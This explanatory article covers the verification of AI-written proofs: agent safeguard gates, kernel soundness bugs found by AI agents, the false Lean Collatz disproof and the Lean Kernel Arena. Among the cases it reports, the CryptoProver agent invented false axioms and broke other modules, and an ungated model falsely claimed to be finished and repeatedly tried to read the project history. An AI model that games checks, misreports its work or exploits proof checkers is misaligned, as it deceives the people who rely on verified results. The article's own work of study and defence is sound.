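An earlier version of The Lean Language Reference recommended Comparator only for high-risk cases. The current version adds "unaligned AI" to its examples of high-risk cases and recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious. The manual defines "malicious" so broadly that the recommendation now covers a lot of ordinary work with AI.

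### Agents with built-in checks

Comparator checks a finished proof. An agent that works on a large project for hours also needs checks along the way, since it may build on an earlier false result.

This lesson came from an early version of CryptoProver. An agent had to fill the 1,178 gaps left by removing all the proofs from a verified version of the cryptographic library curve25519-dalek. The prompt told the agent not to invent axioms or break other modules, but a script enforced only one rule, that the specification must not change.

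In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the library after 451 rounds and $1,452 in model fees. A manual audit then found 11 proofs that relied on invented axioms. Ten of these axioms were false for some inputs. One was that any sequence of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke other modules.

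The agent broke both rules that were stated only in the prompt, but it did not break the rule that the script enforced in any round. The researchers concluded that "rules without gates are only suggestions", where a gate is a mechanical check. They traced the invented axioms to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own earlier work. In a new session, the same model corrected and proved all 11 statements for $45, so the cheating wasn't due to a lack of ability.

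The finished system has eight gates. After each round, it runs Verus and rejects the work if any gate fails.

| Gate | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Admit-count | A round that doesn't reduce the number of gaps |
| Axiom-drift | A new axiom |
| Spec-drift | Any change to the specification the agent is working on |
| Sibling-Verus | A proof that breaks the surrounding module or another file the agent edited |
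| Tooling-drift | Changes to the verifier's settings or the checking scripts |
| Git-recovery | Reading source code from the project's history, where the original proof might be |
| Frozen-edit | Changes to files that are off limits |
| Forbidden-construct | New assumptions, or instructions to accept code without checking it |

Some gates have gaps that other safeguards cover. Axiom-drift checks only for new names, so it would miss a change to an existing axiom, but frozen-edit protects the files that contain the axioms. Git-recovery checks for particular commands and could miss an unusual one, but in the main experiment the researchers also kept the original proofs off the machine.

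The agent can write intermediate specifications for internal functions, but making them weak doesn't help it cheat. Verus must still prove the library's public specifications, which the agent can't change, and weak intermediate specifications make that proof harder.

The researchers also ran the same model without the gates or the rest of the system. It stopped after 7.42 hours, having cost $1,117.17, and claimed to have finished, but the library still had five compiler errors and two verification errors. It had tried 38 times to look through the project's history and five times to download something, all without success. This was one run, and the model also lacked CryptoProver's search tools and method of dividing up the work, so the result doesn't show how much the gates contributed. The researchers acknowledge that the gates block only the kinds of cheating they check for.

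*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* describes Aria, a similar system for Rocq. Before each edit, Aria checks the new text and blocks added imports, proof gaps and axioms. After each turn, it runs the Rocq kernel and confirms that the lemma is still there and its statement is unchanged. The researchers, who call a sound verifier "necessary but not sufficient", added the check on the lemma because an agent that can edit the file could satisfy the kernel by dropping or weakening the lemma.

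With these checks in place, Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. People had already proved these lemmas, so the experiment didn't test what the agent would do when a lemma was false, which is when the incentive to cheat is strongest. Searching edits for forbidden words is also a weaker check than having the proof assistant list the axioms a finished proof uses, because the search could miss an axiom disguised like the one in *AXLE*.

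When models add annotations to a Dafny program, they usually write out the whole program again and may change the code in the process. DafnyPro checks for such changes by using Dafny's own parser to remove the annotations from the model's version and comparing the rest with the original. If anything differs, it rejects the attempt before running the verifier.

According to Banerjee and colleagues, earlier checks missed some changes, and cheating inflated some published results. With this comparison and two other improvements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, verified 86% of the 782 programs in a benchmark. The researchers also used the same parser to repair 70 of the programs, which didn't compile because the benchmark's creators had removed the original annotations with cruder tools. The comparison needs an original program, so it can't help with vericoding.

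## Searching proof checkers for contradictions

Comparator keeps metaprograms away from the final check, but the kernel that performs this check is also a program and can have bugs. A model that can't bypass the kernel could look for one.

### What a kernel checks

Lean and Rocq represent a statement as a type and a proof of it as a term, which is an expression of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q", for example, is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. The kernel works out the type of the term it receives and compares it with the theorem. False is a type with no terms, so a correct kernel never accepts a proof of it.

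If a kernel accepts a proof of False, its acceptance no longer shows that any theorem is true. Suppose it accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal, and even the `Max` that always returns 0 meets its specification.

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), about a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, describes soundness bugs as "rare but not entirely non-existent". The Coq team keeps a list of critical bugs found since version 8.0. The copy shipped with version 8.20 lists 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones. These bugs show where kernels tend to fail, though not all of them lead to a proof of False.

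### Where kernels fail

A kernel must reject functions that never finish. For example, the function defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1 would run forever, and if the kernel accepted the definition, subtracting f(n) from both sides would prove 0 = 1. Rocq prevents this with a guard checker, which accepts a recursive function only if it always calls itself on a smaller piece of its original input, such as a list without its first element.

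This rule, applied literally, would reject many useful functions. Division by repeated subtraction calls itself on the result of a subtraction, which doesn't look like a piece of the input. Rocq can accept it because the guard checker analyzes the subtraction function and confirms that its result is always a piece of the input. Extensions like this help honest users, but they add kernel code that can be wrong. Coq's developers fixed one guard-checker bug in 2008 and another in 2014.

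If the type of all types belonged to itself, a relative of Russell's paradox would also produce a contradiction. Proof assistants therefore arrange types in levels called universes, and the kernel tracks constraints on which universe must be above which. Modules package definitions for reuse, and Coq once failed to save some of their universe constraints in its compiled files. A developer found the bug by running Coq's separate checker on a large mathematical library, and the Coq team judged that users could have exploited it without meaning to.

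Arithmetic is prone to errors because kernels don't compute directly from the definition of a number. In the simplest definition, a number is either zero or the successor of another number, so a million is a million nested successors. Kernels use ordinary computer arithmetic instead, and any mistake in it can contradict the definition. Of the 49 fixed Coq bugs, 19 were in the code that carries out computations inside proofs. One caused integers to be multiplied incorrectly on 32-bit machines. Another caused names to be translated so that True and False became the same.

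Inductive types, which users define by listing every way to build a member, are the remaining weak spot. For each type, the kernel generates an induction rule that lets users prove a statement about all members by proving it for each way of building one. If the kernel accepts an illegal definition or generates a wrong rule, users can prove something false. Nested definitions, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees, are especially hard to check.

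### Stérin's search with Claude

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents to look for proofs of False in Rocq, Lean's official kernel, and two independent Lean checkers, nanoda and lean4lean. The agents had lists of past bugs and expert hints to work from, and they used about 72 hours of computing.

| Checker | Proofs of False found |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
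| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

The agents also found other bugs that did not lead to a contradiction.

Public advisories credit Stérin with two flaws in Rocq's guard checker, which are probably among the seven. In one, the checker failed to follow a recursive function that passed itself to another recursive function. According to an advisory from the security company VulnCheck, this allowed a type T equal to its own negation. Any proof of T would also be a proof that T is false, so assuming T leads to a contradiction, which proves that T is false. But that proof is also a proof of T, so both T and its negation can be proved.

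The other flaw involved functions that call each other. *CVE-2026-72703 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that the checker decided whether an input stayed the same by looking only at each function's calls to itself. One function could therefore pass a growing input to the other and still appear to terminate. VulnCheck describes the result as a number equal to its own successor.

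Listing axioms exposed the false proofs from DeepSeek's prover, but it would not have exposed these two, because neither uses an axiom. For the flaw with the self-negating type, VulnCheck adds that Rocq's report of the theorem's assumptions lists none. Rocq 9.2.0 fixes both flaws.

People kept finding similar bugs after that release. VulnCheck credits Gaëtan Gilbert and Jonathan Brossard with finding a flaw in versions through 9.2.0. If a user switched off the universe check inside one module, part of the kernel left it off after the module ended, even though Rocq reported that it was on. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records a fix in the Rocq 9.3.0 packages for Fedora Linux. VulnCheck credits Yann Leray and Brossard with finding another guard-checker flaw. Its published demonstration needs two extra axioms, so a list of axioms would at least give a reviewer something to question.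 Neither advisory mentions a language model.

### Comparing Rocq with Lean

The agents found seven proofs for Rocq and none for Lean. This is weaker evidence than it seems that Lean's kernel is sounder, because Stérin's hints for Rocq were more precise and gave the agents better places to start. One of the Lean bugs they found could also, in theory, have been exploited to produce a proof for Lean.

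There are reasons to expect some real difference between Lean and Rocq. Lean rewrites recursive definitions in terms of induction rules before they reach the kernel. Its kernel therefore has no guard checker, and Rocq's guard-checker bugs can't occur there in the same form. Rocq's kernel also handles modules that take other modules as parameters, which Lean doesn't have. A fair comparison would still need equally good hints and the same amount of searching for each system.

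The experiment also depended on experts to interpret what the agents found. Claude was cautious, and experts managed to exploit some kernel bugs that it had called harmless. A team that discarded every bug Claude considered harmless would have missed some serious ones. In Anthropic's open-source program, Claude Mythos Preview had the opposite problem and often overrated the severity of bugs.

Turning a minor bug into a proof of something false can take a separate idea. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives an example from tools that check whether two hardware designs are equivalent. Donaldson's group found cases where a tool failed to prove that equivalent designs matched. In these cases the tool only rejects something correct, but its counterexample often contains a wrong value for the design's output. Asking the tool to prove that the design produces this value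 can make it accept a false claim.

### Attacks from inside the Lean process

Two months before Stérin's experiment, James Hanson made Lean's kernel accept a false argument for Fermat's Last Theorem. Hanson posted the attack, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), on the Lean community's forum on January 4. A metaprogram passed the kernel a number stored in an invalid form. The kernel's fast arithmetic then produced incompatible results for two comparisons, which supplied the contradiction.

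Lean's axiom list showed only one standard axiom, and the file passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify. Comparator rejected it, because exporting the proof as text turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, and the proof then failed. SafeVerify's developer released a fix about five and a half hours after Hanson's post. SafeVerify had always been meant to ban unsafe definitions like the one Hanson used, but it checked for them only after an earlier step had skipped them.

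Hanson does not mention using a language model and says the idea came partly from thinking about easier examples of the same trick. The attack is therefore a reminder that people can get past these checks too.

The developers then debated whether the kernel was at fault. SafeVerify's developer argued that if the kernel does its own arithmetic, that arithmetic should withstand bad input. Böving, who develops Comparator, replied that the numbers were "a red herring". The kernel relies on safe Lean code having built every object it receives, and checking this at every step would be impractical. An attacker who can put arbitrary data into the kernel's memory can probably break it in many other ways. Böving suspected that Rocq had the same weakness.

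Lean's developers gave much the same reason when they fixed another bug in July, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel rejected undefined variables in definitions and theorems, but not in opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), a malicious metaprogram could use this gap to prove False or any other theorem. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where such programs "already have other, blunter, ways" to get bad proofs accepted. The developers therefore did not regard the bug as a new route of attack, and Comparator was unaffected.

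This reasoning seems right, and Hanson's attack is an example of a blunter method. Anyone who needed protection from a malicious metaprogram already had to check proofs outside the running Lean process. The bug was still an error in the kernel's own rules, the kind Stérin's agents had searched for. A user who relied on the editor's check mark was exposed to both attacks, whether or not either was new in principle.

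### Bugs that survive the export

The developers' argument does not apply to a bug that also works on an exported proof. Six days after the release with Hulin's fix, Lean's developers fixed such a bug, which was in the handling of nested inductive types and did get past Comparator, according to the notes for version 4.32.2 (2026).

The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, from August 10, 2026, list three more soundness fixes. One concerned Lean's module system, and another concerned a clash between user-chosen names and names the kernel creates for nested types. Neither bug affected people who used Comparator. The third did, and it occurred because Lean failed to recognize that some universe levels could simplify to the level it reserves for logical statements. The developers don't say whether a language model found any of the three bugs.

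Models certainly found the next three flaws, each of which allowed a proof of False in Lean. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported them after using the company's internal models, and Lean 4.34.0 fixed them on September 14. Lean's release notes for that version (2026) place two of the flaws in the kernel and one in the runtime beneath it.

The first kernel flaw was in a shortcut for testing whether two expressions are equal. The test is sound but incomplete, so the kernel can confirm that A equals B and B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and treated every pair in the group as equal. The result of a test could then depend on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. A crafted input used this to create an induction rule whose type did not match what the rule computed. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for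 this flaw.

The other kernel flaw was in the check that prevents users from extracting data from a proof. Lean needs this check because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Without it, a user could write two proofs of one statement, one containing 0 and the other containing 1, extract the numbers and conclude that 0 = 1. The kernel skipped the check when it could not determine whether a term was a proof. It now rejects such terms.

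The runtime flaw was an overflow, like the one in the subtraction version of `Max`. Lean counts the references to each object to determine when to free its memory. An attacker could make the 32-bit counter wrap around, causing Lean to free an object that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this could lead to a proof of `False`.

All three flaws require deliberately constructed input, so mathematicians were unlikely to encounter them by accident. Stérin's agents probably missed at least one of them, since it seems unlikely that all three entered Lean after March. OpenAI used different models and has not published its budget, so it is unclear whether better models or a longer search explains the difference in results.

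Lean's developers also strengthened parts of the kernel where nobody had demonstrated an attack. The kernel now checks the induction rules it generates, which it previously accepted without checking. It also limits computed numbers to 128 MB by default, because a short proof could otherwise make it calculate a number that fills many gigabytes. Building Lean with GMP, the library it uses for large numbers, now requires version 6.3.0 or newer, because older versions have bugs that could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

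Some contradictions in Lean don't involve the kernel's rules. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to test a code-review method. A text-handling function's logical definition disagreed with its compiled version, so a proof using both could reach a contradiction. The company stresses that this was not a kernel soundness bug. The proof explicitly relied on compiled code being correct, and the extra axiom for this appeared in Lean's list of the axioms the proof used.

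### Verifiers without a small kernel

A model could attack Dafny or Verus, which have no small kernel, by looking for a program that verifies even though its postcondition is impossible to satisfy. For `Max`, a faulty solver could report that no pair of numbers violates the postcondition when such a pair exists.

There seems to be no public report of a language model finding a soundness bug in Dafny or Verus. This is only weak evidence that they are sound, because nobody seems to have published a search like Stérin's for either one.

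The closest evidence comes from *Once4All* (2025), which tested solvers. It used language models to write generators that produce test formulas, then ran the formulas through cvc5 and Z3, the solver that both Dafny and Verus use. The tests found 45 bugs, of which developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Some solver bugs only cause a crash, which can't make a verifier accept a wrong program, so the 45 shouldn't all be counted as ways to prove something false. The models also had a narrower job than Stérin's agents, since they wrote testing tools instead of studying a verifier and building a contradiction.

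Researchers have found bugs in these verifiers with ordinary fuzzing. Donaldson cites several projects that fuzzed Dafny's verifier and compiler, including some of Donaldson's own. An earlier project tested the C verifier Frama-C with Csmith, the generator that found the CompCert bugs, and developers fixed fifty bugs as a result. The tests also exposed bugs in Csmith, which sometimes generated programs whose behavior the C standard leaves undefined.

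Solver-based verifiers are hard to test because renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a proof fail or time out, even though the program means the same thing. These failures are inconvenient but are not soundness bugs. However, the same sensitivity might make a real soundness bug appear with only some versions of a formula.

Donaldson is "not fully sold" on how dangerous bugs in verification tools are. That doubt is reasonable for developers trying to write correct programs, since a bug would harm them only if they hit it by chance and it hid a mistake in their code. It is less reassuring if a model is rewarded whenever Dafny accepts its program, because the model may keep trying variations until one passes. A reviewer who suspects the verifier also can't export a complete proof and recheck it with a separate kernel, as a Lean user can, because the usual Dafny workflow doesn't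 produce one.

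## The false Collatz disproof and the use of several independent checkers

In March 2026, Leonardo de Moura argued that a bug in Lean's kernel need not let false proofs through, because users can recheck an exported proof with several independent checkers. An attacker would then need a false proof that all of them accept.

If kernels failed independently and at random, using a few of them would give a lot of protection. If each of three kernels wrongly accepted one bad proof in 100, only one bad proof in a million would get past all three. Stérin's search that month was consistent with this, since the agents found three false proofs for nanoda and lean4lean but none that the official kernel accepted.

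An attacker doesn't choose proofs at random, though. In July 2026, a single false proof got past both the official kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker.

### A disproof that two kernels accepted

The Collatz conjecture is about a rule that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 6, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

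On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. It had no gaps, and Lean accepted it. A correct disproof would have been sensational, but the claim was not absurd. Paulson notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that language models had recently become quite good at finding counterexamples to conjectures.

The false disproof demonstrated a bug in Lean's kernel. Kumar reportedly used it to draw attention to a new company whose product relies on Candle, a verified proof checker that Kumar helped write. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2.

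The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel first replaces "list of trees" with a new auxiliary type, then checks that type.

Types can take parameters; a list type, for example, takes the type of its elements. A phantom parameter is one that none of the type's data mentions. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped any phantom parameter, along with the expression the user had supplied for it. The kernel never checked that expression, so a metaprogram could put nonsense there and use it to prove False.

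Definitions written in the ordinary way could not trigger the bug, because Lean's front end checks the missing expression before passing the definition to the kernel. But a metaprogram can skip the front end and send a definition straight to the kernel. Comparator did not stop the attack because the bad expression was part of the exported definition, and Comparator by default rechecks the export with the same kernel.

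Nanoda did check the phantom parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. A projection is an expression that takes one field out of a structure, such as the first number out of a pair. Nanoda didn't check that the type named in a projection was the type of the value. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's disproof contained a malformed projection in the one place that the official kernel didn't check. A week-old copy of nanoda checked that place but accepted the projection.

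### What is left of the argument for several kernels

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the attack needed two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. That is true in this case, since an updated nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

The case weakens the idea that every extra kernel multiplies the difficulty of an attack. An attacker who knows one bug in each kernel can try to put both into a single proof, so the work of finding the bugs adds up instead of multiplying. The attacker still has to combine the bugs, but that was unusually easy here. The official kernel ignored one expression entirely, so the attacker could fill it with whatever fooled the other checker. Lean's release notes for 4.32.2 make the same point. Two bugs in kernels that both inspect the whole proof would probably be harder to combine, since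 an expression that fools one kernel might make the other reject the proof.

How the AI model came to use the nanoda bug also matters. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. If it had, the attack used one new bug and one published bug, and updating promptly is a good defense. If it hadn't, the model found bugs in two kernels by itself, and updating would not have stopped the same attack a few weeks earlier. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested a third explanation, that people found both bugs in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

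Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, was more skeptical of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that had passed through a proof assistant's own kernel. Storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them uses a lot of memory, and Paulson compared this to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Isabelle follows an older design in which the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so it doesn't need to store proofs. Paulson acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

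Paulson's claim has at least one near counterexample, because Coq's separate checker exposed the missing universe constraints described earlier, although it shares code with Coq's kernel. Better evidence came after Paulson wrote. One of the kernel flaws that OpenAI's models found was in the shortcut for comparing expressions, and it could make Lean's official kernel accept a proof of False in versions up to 4.33.0. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, checkers that work out the induction rule for themselves reject the same proof. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 also recommend nanoda as protection against bugs that survive the export.

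In these later cases, people already had the exploit when they tried it on other kernels, so Paulson may still be right that independent checkers have rarely caught an unknown error in practice. But a second checker does sometimes catch an error that the first one misses. If a system doesn't store proofs, someone who doubts its kernel has no finished proof to check with another kernel.

A second kernel adds much less assurance if its author copied the first. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same phantom-parameter bug as the official C++ kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from that kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says lean4lean is derived directly from the C++ kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". A user who checked the disproof with both kernels would have run almost the same test twice.

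### Brossard's advisory

On August 2, Jonathan Brossard sent a public security mailing list an account of the bug that differs from the maintainers' account. The main differences between Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, and Lean's developers are these:

| Point | Brossard's advisory | Lean's developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The kernel accepted projections that named the wrong type, helped by a hash collision | The kernel never checked the expression in the phantom parameter |
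| Discovery | Gopinathan found the bug | Kumar found it and Gopinathan reported it |
| Stable versions affected | Up to 4.31.0 | Those before 4.32.2 |
| Stable version with the fix | None yet | 4.32.2, released on July 28 |
| Why nanoda accepted the disproof | No separate bug mentioned | An unrelated bug, already fixed |

A hash is a short number that a program computes from an expression to speed up comparisons. In a collision, two different expressions have the same hash. Brossard describes real parts of the exploit, since Kumar's disproof used a malformed projection and a collision to disguise it. But Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which was made from the disproof, calls the projection "merely the payload". If the developers had added only a check on projections, an attacker could have put another malformed expression in the same unchecked place.

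The mistake about releases could have affected users directly, because Brossard told them to install a nightly build (an automatic daily version for developers) even though a stable version with the fix had been out for five days.

Other parts of the advisory are sounder. It advises organizations to recheck existing proofs with a repaired kernel. It also points out that Lean had no published security policy and had not turned on private vulnerability reporting on GitHub, so people who found bugs had no obvious way to report them confidentially. Brossard rated the bug 7.1 out of 10 for severity and asked for an entry in the public vulnerability database.

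The advisory also warns about certified products. The highest levels of Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, require formal verification, and Brossard argues that any certificate based on Lean proofs would be in doubt until someone rechecked the proofs. Brossard names no certified product that relies on Lean. An honest proof would almost certainly pass the recheck, because the exploit needed a deliberately malformed definition.

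Both sides expect more such bugs. Brossard quotes de Moura as writing, "This is going to keep happening."

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to test every available Lean checker on the same exported proofs. It had five checkers by late February and 36 by late November. The tests now include 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable.

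The table gives results for six of the checkers. Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library. The Arena calculates the times from the number of processor instructions.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs not accepted | Time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, Lean 4.35.0 | C++ | 0 | 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 63 seconds |
| ind-models | Lean | 0 | 0 | 36.0 minutes |
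| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 2 | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 40.3 minutes |
| metalean-fast | Lean | 5 | 4 | Rejected Mathlib |

Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept no invalid proof, and 12 of those also accept every valid one. Only metalean-fast still accepts the test made from the Collatz disproof. Rechecking takes less time than Paulson's comparison with a spare car suggests. The fastest checker checks all of Mathlib in about a minute, though the exported file takes up 5.9 GB.

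A perfect score means only that a checker handles the bugs people have already found and turned into tests. The official kernel has a perfect score today, yet earlier versions accepted several of these invalid proofs before anyone knew about the bugs. The developer of a kernel written in the new language Vow describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts" in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, but it accepted two invalid proofs in the Arena's tests.

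The checkers are also less independent than their number suggests. Some entries are two builds of the same code, such as kefir and kefir-wasm. Nine checkers accept at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accept the same one, a test of induction rules for nested types. Two pairs among the six seem to be related programs, but that still leaves four separate projects that accept the same invalid proof. If programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, several kernels are much more likely to fail together than the one-in-a-million calculation implies.

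It helps to know where a checker's code came from. For instance, kiota's developer describes it in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* as written from scratch and "Not a nanoda fork". Kiota also computes some facts about inductive types instead of trusting the ones supplied in an exported file.

Even developers who write a checker from scratch have to decide what it should do, and Lean has no complete written standard. In the forum discussion *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) admitted to having little to rely on as a specification except the official kernel. When nanoda accepted a kind of declaration that the official kernel rejected, Breitner counted it as an error even though nobody could use it to prove False, and nanoda's developer added the check. Such agreement makes the checkers easier to compare, but a developer who treats the official kernel as the standard may also copy its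 mistakes.

The checkers still disagree on corner cases, including one close to the Collatz bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* contains a nested type with a parameter that is well formed but is not the one the definition requires. The July fix alone wouldn't catch this, because it checks only that the expression is well formed. The official kernel now rejects the test, while nanoda and lean4lean accept it. Nobody knows how to prove False from this example.

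Lean's developers add tests as people report bugs, and the searches by OpenAI's models have been a useful source of bug reports. The Arena has tests for both of the kernel flaws that Daniel Selsam reported. One of these flaws, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"*, produces the same result even in a fresh session with no stored comparisons, so repairing the comparison shortcut would not have fixed it.

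### Kernels with proofs of their own

A proof about the kernel could rule out unknown bugs, which tests can't do. Such a proof is the long-term purpose of lean4lean. Carneiro and others are writing a formal description of Lean's type theory and a proof that the lean4lean kernel follows it.

The proof of consistency does not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura says the developers would have found the bug when they tried to complete this part. That seems likely, because they would have had to prove that the kernel checks every part of a definition, which it didn't. But the unfinished proof could not protect anyone who relied on lean4lean in July.

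A finished proof would have limits too. The developers are writing it in Lean, so a bug in Lean could in principle hide a mistake in the proof meant to rule out such bugs. Checking the proof with several unrelated kernels would reduce this risk. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also means that Lean can't prove its own consistency from its own axioms unless it is inconsistent, so any proof of its consistency needs stronger assumptions.

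Candle, the checker that Kumar helped write, is much further along. It is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, and its developers have proved its kernel correct down to the machine code. They could do this partly because HOL Light's logic is simpler than Lean's. The kernel has no built-in rules for inductive types, so code outside the kernel constructs each new type from more basic definitions and proves the induction rule. A mistake in that code makes the construction fail but can't create a false theorem.

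Paulson prefers this approach. In the title of a post, Paulson asks why Lean and similar systems put so much into the kernel, and the post includes Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". The Collatz bug supports the objection, since it was in code that a HOL kernel doesn't contain. The drawback is that Candle can't check Lean proofs, and moving Mathlib to another logic would be an enormous job.

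Breitner is working on a compromise called lean-inductive-models. Lean users would keep writing inductive types as they do now. After Lean created a type, a program would translate it into simpler forms, and a kernel for a smaller type theory would check the result. That kernel would be easier to prove correct, and bugs in the translation program would not endanger soundness as long as the kernel checked every translation. The Arena's ind-models entry, which appears to come from this project, gives the right answer on every valid and invalid test and takes only slightly longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

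### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, two people who work on formal methods bet $256 on whether a flawed proof by an AI would fool experts within a year. The loser will pay the winner's chosen charity. To settle the bet in favor of "yes", a proof must meet all of these conditions:

- An AI generated it, and it passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it, for example because it claims an important result.
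- They need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed.

The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem statement.

A researcher with a background in cybersecurity is betting that this will happen. Companies have a strong financial incentive to train models on theorem proving, because a program can grade the answers, and such training keeps producing models that cheat. The researcher thinks this training may already have produced attacks on Lean, since it is not publicly known whether OpenAI deliberately looked for all the soundness bugs it found or noticed some when a model cheated.

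A Lean programmer who writes and reviews metaprograms for a living took the other side of the bet. They also expect more soundness bugs and more cheating, and disagree only about whether experts would find the cheating within two days. Most attacks need unusual commands that a text search can find. Experts can also load the exported proof into a clean copy of Lean, where the attacker's code can't run, and examine it there in many ways.

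The Collatz disproof is the programmer's best example. When someone writes its malformed definition as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. The interactive editor also fails when a user tries to inspect the definition. An expert could run the first test automatically on every definition in a suspicious proof.

These tests work well against an attack that depends on skipping Lean's front end, but they would be less useful against a bug that ordinary code could trigger. Proof size is another difficulty, and the programmer worries about a small exploit inside a very large proof, now that models can write millions of lines.

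The programmer hardly discusses wrong theorem statements, and the argument is weakest there. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested a wrong statement of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The experiment replaced an exact equation with a subtraction. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero, and 3 + 3 − 20 counts as 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfied the altered statement for every even number from 6 upward. All six kernels in Comparator Live correctly accepted the proof because the theorem as written was true, so adding a seventh kernel wouldn't have helped.

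Karazoupis published this on December 4 and explained the trick in the same paper, so it doesn't settle the bet. Nothing else seems to have settled it by early December 2026, and the bet runs until September 2027.

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that AI-generated Lean code is an important signal but needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody has yet run those tests systematically on OpenAI's collection. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, but none of those had Lean code.

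## Bugs in runtimes, compilers and unverified parts

Even when a sound kernel has checked a true theorem about a program, the program can still crash because of the software beneath or around it. In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, looked for such failures in lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean.

The library is a Lean version of zlib, a C library that a huge number of programs use to compress data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, ran the project. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) reports that the agents used ordinary Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving, and worked with little human guidance. The work took about a week, and the main proof runs to 32,000 lines, according to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026).

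### The attack on lean-zip

Gopinathan describes the experiment in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes. Gopinathan removed lean-zip's theorems, specifications and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Gopinathan also removed the parts that call the original C library, then gave Claude the remaining Lean code and a server.

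Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, and they executed the program 105.8 million times in total. They covered six entry points to the library, including those for ZIP files, gzip files and raw DEFLATE, the compression method that both formats use. Claude also built versions of the program that stop when they misuse memory or do something the C standard leaves undefined, and it wrote 48 test files by hand, based on old zlib vulnerabilities.

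Four inputs crashed lean-zip. Gopinathan reports a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime and a denial-of-service bug in lean-zip's ZIP parser. Claude found no memory error in the verified code.

### One unchecked number

Both bugs involve a number that an attacker can choose. A ZIP file lists the compressed size of each file inside it, and lean-zip's parser called the runtime to read that many bytes without first checking the size of the ZIP file itself. A 156-byte ZIP file could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would run out of memory and stop. The standard `unzip` program makes this check.

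A size close to 2⁶⁴ had a worse effect. To store n bytes, the runtime needs n + 24 bytes of memory, because each array begins with a 24-byte header. It calculated this sum with 64-bit integers, which go back to zero at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23.

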